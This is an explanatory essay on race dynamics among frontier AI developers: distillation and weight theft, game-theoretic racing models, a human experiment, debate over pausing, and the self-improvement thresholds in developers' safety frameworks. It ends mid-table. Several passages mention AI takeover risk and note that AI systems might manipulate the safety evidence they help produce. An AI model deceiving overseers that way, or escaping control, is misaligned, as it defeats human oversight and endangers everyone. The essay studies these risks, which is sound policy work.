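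Staff who change employers take knowledge with them, and this probably matters more between American companies than between countries. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much and can offer less compute for experiments.

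Of the ways followers catch up, distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, has the best figures. IFP estimates that it recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months of lead that the difference in compute should produce. The result fits Epoch's measured gap, but the evidence is scarce and comes mainly from experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of copying together recover somewhat more. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that in July 2026 Anthropic argued for tighter export controls because, it said, Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic would gain commercially from such controls, though IFP's estimate is consistent with its claim that distillation helps rivals catch up.

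Developers have begun to limit distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99%. But a customer who uses a model to write software still has to see the code and most of the steps the model takes, and a rival can train on those and check the results by running tests. Software engineering, the skill that a self-improvement loop needs most, is therefore also the easiest to copy. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese developers have copied most in this area and are closest to the United States there. One campaign by Alibaba, aimed at software engineering and long tasks, involved 151 million exchanges with a model.

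If someone stole the model's weights, the developer's lead in capability would end at once. The thief would still need chips to run the model and would not automatically learn how to train the next one, but could use the stolen model to work on that problem.

When the leader's work leaks, faster progress by the leader can also speed up a rival. Suppose a rival seven months behind moves at the usual pace, but would move at only half that pace without copying the leader. If the boost from copying is proportional to the gap, it shrinks as the rival catches up.

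- If the leader stops, the rival slows down as it gets closer and needs 9.7 months to catch up instead of 7.
- If the leader goes at half pace, the gap halves about every ten months but never closes.
- If the leader doubles its pace, the gap widens towards 21 months, and the rival, with more to copy, also approaches twice the usual pace.

In the last case the leader is further ahead, but the whole field is moving twice as fast, so everyone has less time to prepare. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The share of one half is an assumption. mtslive's *America First* proposes measuring this share by working out how much of each new foreign model derives from the public capabilities of American ones.

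### When the rival might not overtake

If followers depend on the leader this heavily, a slowdown by the leader might slow everyone. mtslive speculatively argues this about the United States and China. ChinaTalk concludes more firmly that limits on American companies' compute or on their use of AI in research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei understates the lead, because Chinese developers that caught up would have to push the frontier forward themselves.

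There is some evidence against this. mtslive acknowledges that Chinese companies invented several techniques that American ones now use, so they can do original work. Goldstein argues that the American advantage rests mainly on compute and that China is determined to erase it. China would have little time to do that during a slowdown of a few months, but might have enough during one of several years.

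The objection is also much stronger for countries than for companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are weeks apart, and each does its own frontier research. If one of them stopped alone, the other two would lose little, and Chinese developers could keep copying from those two. So followers' dependence on leaders is a reason to think that American developers could slow down together without a treaty, but it gives a single company very little protection.

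How long the lead lasts also depends on how the developer slows down. If it stops improving its models but keeps selling the best one, rivals get both time to catch up and outputs to learn from. ChinaTalk argues that if it keeps improving its models but releases them six months later, rivals lose about six months of fresh outputs, and the real gap may hold or even widen. But delaying releases doesn't slow a self-improvement loop inside the company.

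A reckless rival may also be interrupted if its agents damage its own systems, it loses customers after an accident, or a government steps in, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic, though for national security reasons. These interruptions would have to be long to change the outcome. A rival moving at 1.9 times the usual pace would have to be stopped about 47% of the time to average the usual pace. An interruption caused by a serious loss of control would come too late, because that is what the careful developer was trying to prevent.

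### Spending a lead

A developer that is ahead can slow down by some amount before a rival catches up. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* gave an early version of this idea, claiming that only a healthy lead would leave democracies a margin of error during an intelligence explosion. But the margin improves safety only if the leader uses it to work on safety. A company that uses three months of lead to improve its product still has the same safety problems and less time to solve them.

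In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the value of a delay depends on what developers do with it. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. Today's models do show it, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

No developer has a large enough lead to stop for a year without being overtaken. That would take a 12-month lead over a rival moving at the usual pace, and almost 23 months over one moving at 1.9 times that pace. The leading American companies are a few months ahead of one another at most. Together they have a lead of perhaps seven to nine months over China, which might let them all stop for a good part of a year if Chinese developers did not speed up. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says that if democracies slow down by more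 than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

A developer that slows down can use some of the time to make its lead harder to steal. Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed training a new model partly to guard against theft of its weights, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on the personal blog Tech Trenches. The post objects that nobody outside the company can confirm the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is finished.

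A leader may also never use its lead to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody gave her a clear answer. The policies she reviewed seemed to be based on the assumption that a larger lead is always better. She lists recursive self-improvement among the proposed ways to widen a lead, which would mean running the dangerous process to gain time to make it safe.

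## Why a developer that sees the danger may still go on

A developer that slows down alone can lose its lead within months, so it may go on even if it takes the danger seriously. Whether going on serves its interests depends on what it expects its rivals to do, how much it would mind if one of them won, and how much danger it adds by hurrying.

### A game with two developers

A small game with invented numbers illustrates the incentives. Two developers are each trying to build the first self-improving system, and each chooses to be careful or to race. If the winner avoids disaster, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much the loser minds losing. A disaster gives both 0. At e = 0, a developer doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. A careful winner avoids disaster with probability 0.95 and a racing winner with probability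 0.7. A racer always beats a careful rival, and two developers that make the same choice each win half the time.

| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | Developer's expected payoff | If e = 0.3 | If e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.95 × (1 − e/2) | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Race | Careful | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Careful | Race | 0.70 × (1 − e) | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Race | Race | 0.70 × (1 − e/2) | 0.60 | 0.42 |

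If the rival races, the developer does best by racing too, for any e above 0. A careful developer would certainly lose, while a racing one would win half the time, and the chance of disaster is 30% either way.

If the rival is careful, racing guarantees victory but raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 30%. Racing is then the better choice for the developer only if 0.70 is more than 0.95 × (1 − e/2), so e must be above about 0.53.

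When e is below 0.53, two careful developers have no reason to change course as long as each trusts the other to stay careful. This is a trust dilemma, and the trust required rises quickly with e. At e = 0.1, a developer should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 15% chance that its rival will be careful too. That threshold rises to about 49% at e = 0.3 and about 93% at e = 0.5.

When e is above 0.53, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both were careful. Trust no longer helps, because a developer would race even if it knew its rival would be careful. Restraint then needs enforcement. At e = 0.8, a developer gains 0.13 by racing against a careful rival, so the penalty for racing would have to exceed 0.13.

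People in the industry often describe their position as a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (CNN, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma".

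The public evidence fits a trust dilemma as well as it fits a prisoner's dilemma. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country paused. "I think so," he replied, in an exchange reproduced in Shapira's *Special Report*. His answer doesn't show which game developers are in, because they prefer a joint pause to a joint race in both. The games differ in whether a company would secretly continue after its rivals had stopped, and no chief executive has a reason to answer that question candidly.

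### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of such a race comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The payoffs are the same as in the two-developer game, and Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity".

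The maximum µ represents how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is large, teams usually differ widely in capability, so a team gains little by dropping a precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

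Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
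| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in every column. More enmity does too, except when there are only two teams and neither knows its own or the other's capability, where the chance stays at zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims.

They were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team wins, but its lead over the second team limits how safe it can be. Its safety level is that lead divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the winner has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. A close race between well-informed rivals is therefore the most dangerous kind, and the leading American developers are only weeks apart on public indexes.

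However, more teams can make the race safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can also be safer if all teams know every team's capability than if each knows only its own.

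The race also leaves the teams worse off. With five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 and no information, each team's expected payoff is 0.08, compared with 0.20 if all chose full safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a promise by AI companies to share extraordinary profits. If the losers receive part of the winnings, losing is less bad for them, so e falls.

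The model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out much of what real developers can do. Its teams choose only once, and they cannot watch one another, retaliate or sign an agreement. The model also assumes that all teams are equally good at safety and that every precaution slows a team down.

### Later models

Some later work models the race over many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that follow safety procedures pay a cost and advance at normal speed, while those that ignore them avoid the cost and advance faster. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more become more common. In its model, the risk falls only on the developer that cuts corners, as it would if a faulty product ruined its maker. But a system that escaped everyone's control would also harm careful developers.

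*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes the opposite, that a catastrophe hits everyone. Investors usually gain by waiting when a costly and irreversible project may fail. But if the catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, its size doesn't affect the choice between leading and following, so the choice depends on the fear of coming second. This reasoning holds only if a catastrophe is about equally likely no matter who goes first or how fast they go. In the two-developer game, racing makes disaster six times as likely, which is why two developers with a low e can both choose to be careful.

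Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises a model in which two firms can choose to stop advancing. Each firm's advances raise the chance of an event that would permanently destroy both firms' profits. If each firm can monitor the other precisely enough, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, sees the same reluctance to stop first among real companies. Clark, whose own company, Anthropic, is competing to develop AI, concludes that stability depends on some transparency about development and on each firm being able to regard the other as rational and trustworthy.

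Clark's conclusion and the finding that information makes a race more dangerous can both be right, because the two models involve different information. The teams in the 2013 model learn how close their rivals are and can respond only by adjusting their own safety. The firms in the newer model learn whether their rival has stopped, and can respond by stopping too. Inspectors could provide the useful information without the harmful kind by confirming that a company was keeping to a limit but not publishing how capable its unreleased models were.

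### An experiment with 338 people

Most of this literature is theoretical, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each additional round.

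A player who won or tied also faced a risk of a setback, which grew with that player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in a preregistered plan that people would play more safely when the maximum was higher and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players behaved about the same with a 60% maximum as with a 90% one, and they often chose unsafe development even at 90%.

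Players responded more to their opponents. In the fullest analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, although the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Players who began with an unsafe choice were more likely to make unsafe choices later.

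Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them. The participants were not running companies, and an accident would have hurt only the player who caused it. Still, the strongest pattern fits the trust dilemma, in which a developer's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. It also suggests that a warning about the size of the risk may change behaviour less than seeing a rival hold back.

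### "Better us than someone worse"

A developer that sees the danger can also give an unselfish reason to go on. It can argue that if someone is going to build the system anyway, it is better for a careful developer to build it first.

This assumes that the system would arrive at about the same time even if the careful developer dropped out. That is more plausible if the developer is one of several closely matched companies than if it is a leader whose rivals depend on copying it.

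The argument also assumes that the developer is safer than whoever would win in its place. Suppose, in the two-developer game, that the rival would race and avoid disaster with probability 0.5, while the careful developer would avoid it with probability 0.7 if it also raced. If the careful developer stands aside, the chance of disaster is 50%. If it joins the race and wins half the time, the chance falls to 40%, so racing is right even for a developer that doesn't care who wins. But as with the unilateralist's curse, the developer that most overestimates its own safety will think it has the strongest reason to race.

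The argument for taking part holds only if doing so doesn't make the race much more dangerous. If the careful developer's entry makes both sides hurry, and each side's chance of avoiding disaster falls by 10 percentage points, to 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.5, the same as if the careful developer had stayed out. Each developer persuaded by the argument also adds a competitor to the race. In the 2013 model, with no information, µ = 2 and e = 1, adding a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 60%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing makes the United States and China less likely to cooperate on safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

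Finally, the argument requires that the developer have no better option, and this is its weakest point. Against a careful rival, racing raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 30%. A developer that uses the argument must therefore be confident that its rival will race, but by racing, it also makes the rival confident that the developer will race.

### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a middle way between not building AI, which he thinks would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which he considers reckless. Anthropic tries to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that developers compete on safety in what he calls a "race to the top".

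Amodei's idea is that good practices spread through the market, and he insists that the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, though it works to some extent for others.

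Amodei cites his own experience as evidence but gives no measurements. In at least one recent case that supports him, OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. But persuading a rival to admit evaluators is much easier than persuading it to give up months of progress. Zvi objects that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the safety at the "top" is still far from adequate. He adds that a company doesn't need to lead if it can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes it can.

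Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they couldn't.

The concern about authoritarian states is a reason not to stop alone, but it gives little reason to oppose a halt that includes China. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of people who confuse the two. In its imaginary dialogue, one speaker keeps proposing a pause that America and China would both enforce, and the other keeps replying that America can't pause by itself. Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Zvi also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how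 he would notice if he were wrong.

Other critics think the argument is mainly an excuse. When Anthropic published its June statement on self-improvement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the company wanted to rush ahead and was using less cautious developers as its justification. His article *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* called the statement "cost-free" rhetoric, timed to suit a planned sale of shares. The timing doesn't show that the argument is wrong, but a company that profits from a conclusion should offer stronger evidence for it than its chief executive's word.

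### The case for stopping

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a developer should stop regardless of what its rivals do. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) argues that anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay or prevent it, without conditions. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström calculates that even if nothing progressed during those waits, six more generations of Claude would give the world only 84 extra days.

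In the two-developer game, a developer that holds back against a racer doesn't make a disaster any less likely. Häggström's principle still applies, because it is about what a developer may do, whatever others would do in its place. There is also a case for stopping based on consequences, since the game leaves out how one developer's exit affects the others. In the 2013 model, the chance of disaster falls when a team drops out, because the remaining teams have less reason to take risks. With µ = 2 and e = 1, going from five teams to four lowers that chance by 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on what the teams know. But all teams in that model are alike, and the benefit could disappear if the safest one left.

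Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes SURA, his term for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and that survival will then depend on developers that care about alignment and have staff who know how to work on it. If those companies and employees stop, they give up that chance of survival. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi calls this Alexander's strongest point but thinks that employees who resign and speak out make a pause more likely. Zvi also rejects the claim that doing something wrong is acceptable because someone else would do it anyway.

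Alexander's objection is weaker against a temporary stop. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if no other company follows. The company would keep its safety researchers and could return to the race, though with a smaller lead.

Paul Christiano would make the length of a pause depend on security. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he spoke as a private citizen to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that developers will build superintelligence within a year if there is no slowdown. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that time closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers go at full speed.

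Christiano argues that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligent system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Competition with China, a common argument for racing, thus becomes a reason to pause, because a lead has little value if China can steal it. Christiano's probabilities are personal judgements, but his argument about theft would still matter if the true risk were much smaller.

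Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that stopping AI too little is far more dangerous than stopping it too much, and that people are unlikely to forget about a technology with such large benefits. She compares people who fear a permanent stop to a person on fire who refuses water in case they can never get warm again. The comparison leaves out people who would die of diseases that earlier AI might have cured, a harm that Amodei takes seriously. But a large enough catastrophe would end the benefits that a pause would only delay.

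### When states race

The argument for building first is often about countries. Supporters of a national race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that they count against racing.

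The advantage would be decisive only if the system brought a very sudden jump in power, since otherwise rivals could keep up. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman infer three dangers from this.

- Other nuclear powers would see the project as a threat to their existence. They might sabotage or attack data centres and chip factories before it was finished, and a project of that size would be hard to hide.
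- A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. The sudden jump that the advantage requires is also when loss of control is most likely.
- Whoever controlled the system would have enormous power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to restrain.

A state must overcome all three to win. Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers joint restraint and races only if it expects the others to race.

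The two-developer game shows that this conclusion depends on how large the dangers are, as well as on whether they exist. A government that fears for its survival might consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, which would make its e 1. At the original odds, it would race even against a careful rival. It would hold back only if racing succeeded less than half as often as being careful, or less than 47.5% of the time. If a state had a 75% chance of getting past each of the three dangers, independently, it would get past them all 42% of the time, and restraint would be stable. If each chance were 80%, it would get past them all 51% of the time, and it would race.

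The game is too pessimistic in one respect. Its careful developers still compete, and one of them wins. But under the restraint Katzke and Futerman have in mind, nobody builds superintelligence and no state has to lose.

Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are well informed, but real governments may disagree about the risk of losing control of AI as much as researchers do. A government that doubts it could lose control may still see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. If AI improved gradually, no state would gain a decisive advantage from being first, so the argument for a sprint would fail. Much of Katzke and Futerman's case against a sprint would no longer apply either.

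*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Investors, staff and sincere disagreement

In these models each developer acts as a single person with fixed aims. But a company also has investors, and its earlier promises to them and to its suppliers limit what it can do later. Anthropic is preparing to raise more than $100 billion by selling shares to the public, according to press reports collected in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece. The company has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of that, so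 it would owe roughly $414 billion even if it paused.

A company could honour those contracts during a pause by using the chips to serve customers or to do safety research. But it would need revenue to pay for the chips, and customers may prefer a rival with a better model. Public shareholders would also see the cost of a pause in every quarterly report.

Staff can make a developer more likely to stop or more likely to go on. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on safety at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for making Anthropic's systems safe, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than one in ten within a decade, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. He still works there. Resignations like Coxon's draw public attention to the danger,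 but they can leave a company with fewer people who would object to the next risky step.

Some people don't believe the danger is that large. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is not a quantity of power that can keep growing towards omniscience. He says any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the trend continues AI will eventually surpass people. His reply doesn't establish how much damage such a system could do, or how much a few months of extra care would reduce the risk.

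The answer to that last question greatly affects the two-developer game. If a developer believes racing lowers the chance of avoiding disaster only from 95% to 90%, it will race against a careful rival once e exceeds about 0.11, compared with 0.53 in the original game. If it believes the chance falls to 50%, it will race only when e is above 0.95. Two developers with the same attitude to losing can therefore choose differently if they read the evidence differently. A developer that expects to profit from racing also has a motive to accept the lower estimate of the risk.

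David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts that the companies are trapped. He argues that labs that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval, and that they are seeking protection from competition when they ask for government action. No law forces a company to race, and a rule written by the leading developers could keep out smaller ones. But a developer can want a joint slowdown and still lose by slowing down alone. In the game, this happens for every e above 0 when the rival races.

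## What developers have promised about self-improving AI

A developer that would slow down only if its rivals did can promise in advance what would make it stop. Frontier developers publish such promises in safety frameworks, which match dangerous capabilities to safeguards. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but the ones Meta and xAI published in 2025 did not.

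### The thresholds

The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (effective 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| Developer and level | Threshold | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security research, full logging of AI development, alignment tests, published risk reports |
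| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strong security, and safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has defined adequate ones |
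| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | Stronger protection of weights, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Still stronger protection of weights, and the same review |

Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years of ordinary progress in one. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Double the rate would then mean an 81-fold gain in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

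OpenAI's Critical level is much harder to reach. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, takes "several months" to mean six and estimates that a developer would make about three years' progress before the threshold applied. Six months at five times the old pace produces as much progress as two and a half years at the old pace. A company moving at four times its 2024 pace would never reach the level by this route. The critique adds that OpenAI does not define a model generation or explain how to compare releases. Even estimates of ordinary progress in training algorithms are very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months in the Epoch AI figure it cites.

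The High level, which GPT-6.2 Astra reached in November, has a lower threshold than Critical and requires less of OpenAI. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but a High rating does not by itself stop staff from using the model to build the next one. Only the Critical level requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. This difference matters more for a self-improvement loop than for most dangers because the loop runs inside the company.

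Each company decides for itself whether it has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and any plans that follow from it. If they justify going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must also approve. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

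Google DeepMind recommends its security levels for the whole field and warns that they achieve much less if only one developer adopts them. The other two companies also make some of their promises depend on what rivals do, but in importantly different ways.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's central promise applied regardless of what its rivals did. In 2024 the company restated that it would not train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 allowed Anthropic to deploy or even store a model beyond a threshold only with the required protections. If the company could not put them in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

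Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this system on 24 February. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers are far stricter than its own plans. It recommends that, at the automated R&D threshold, every developer make a strong argument that even hackers backed by a leading state could not steal its weights and cause a catastrophe. The developer's protections should also hold against malicious insiders, including its chief executive. By then, AI may be producing much of the evidence for the safety argument, so developers should consider that their AI systems might have manipulated it. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security projects,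 record all critical development work, use AI to search the records for threats, and test its models' alignment. It also has a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments".

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Keeping the old promise could therefore make the world less safe.

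Here Anthropic applies the argument about overtaking to its own policy. The argument has a reasonable factual basis, since a developer that stops alone can lose its lead within months. But Anthropic says in the same passage that the situation had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise because it expected that keeping it would become harmful. A rival or government that had counted on the promise learned that Anthropic might revise any of its voluntary promises before they became a burden. Some outsiders also felt misled, because employees had told them they could hold the company to the earlier policy.

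GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. It credits the new risk reports and roadmap with improving transparency, although both still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. Its main concern is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The new policy gives less protection than the old one, but it is more candid, since the old one could have misled people if Anthropic was never going to follow it.

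Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the automated R&D threshold.

- If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
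- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither commitment covers a close race in which some rivals are careless or nobody can tell how careful they are. But the argument about restraint is about this situation, which is also the most likely one because the leading American companies are only weeks apart. Even when Anthropic is ahead, its duty to wait ends if it loses its lead.

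Outside these two situations, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause. Freedom Bunker also reports Anthropic's 14-day wait for new frontier models, which applies whatever its rivals do.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it lower its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements only if it rigorously confirms that the risks have actually changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

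The requirement to acknowledge the change publicly is valuable because OpenAI would break its own rules if it weakened its safeguards secretly. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because once a dangerous system is on the market, a second one may add little danger, and a third even less. Several companies could each truthfully conclude that their own release changed almost nothing, even though their releases together had made protection much worse.

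OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival prevents it from being as careless as the least careful developer, but lets it be only slightly more careful. OpenAI must also judge the rival's protections from outside, and it can learn little from a rival's public model about who could steal the model's weights.

Fortune (2025) reported that the policy change divided AI safety and security experts, and that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Several experts praised OpenAI for publishing its framework voluntarily. Fortune (2025) also reported criticism from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and others in connection with the adjustment clause. The online critique of the Critical level calls the clause an "escape hatch".

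The clause is poorly suited to self-improving AI because it applies when a rival releases a system. A rival could run a dangerous self-improvement loop for months without releasing anything. On a strict reading, OpenAI could not then relax its safeguards under the clause, even though the pressure to do so would be greatest.

OpenAI's clause lets it loosen its safeguards if one rival is careless, but Anthropic's second commitment requires it to match its rivals only if all of them are careful. Suppose each company has four rivals, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of keeping good safeguards. The chance that at least one is careless, giving OpenAI a reason to adjust, is 34%. The chance that all four are careful is 66%, and Anthropic must also have strong evidence of this before its commitment applies. As the number of rivals grows, OpenAI is more likely to have a reason to loosen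 its safeguards, and Anthropic is less likely to have to tighten its own.

### A pledge that waits for the others

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. That is a prediction about its own behaviour, which makes it weaker than a promise.

Whether a pledge like this can start a slowdown depends on what other developers have pledged. For example, five developers might each be willing to stop once a certain number of the others have stopped.

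| How many others must stop first, for each of the five | What happens |
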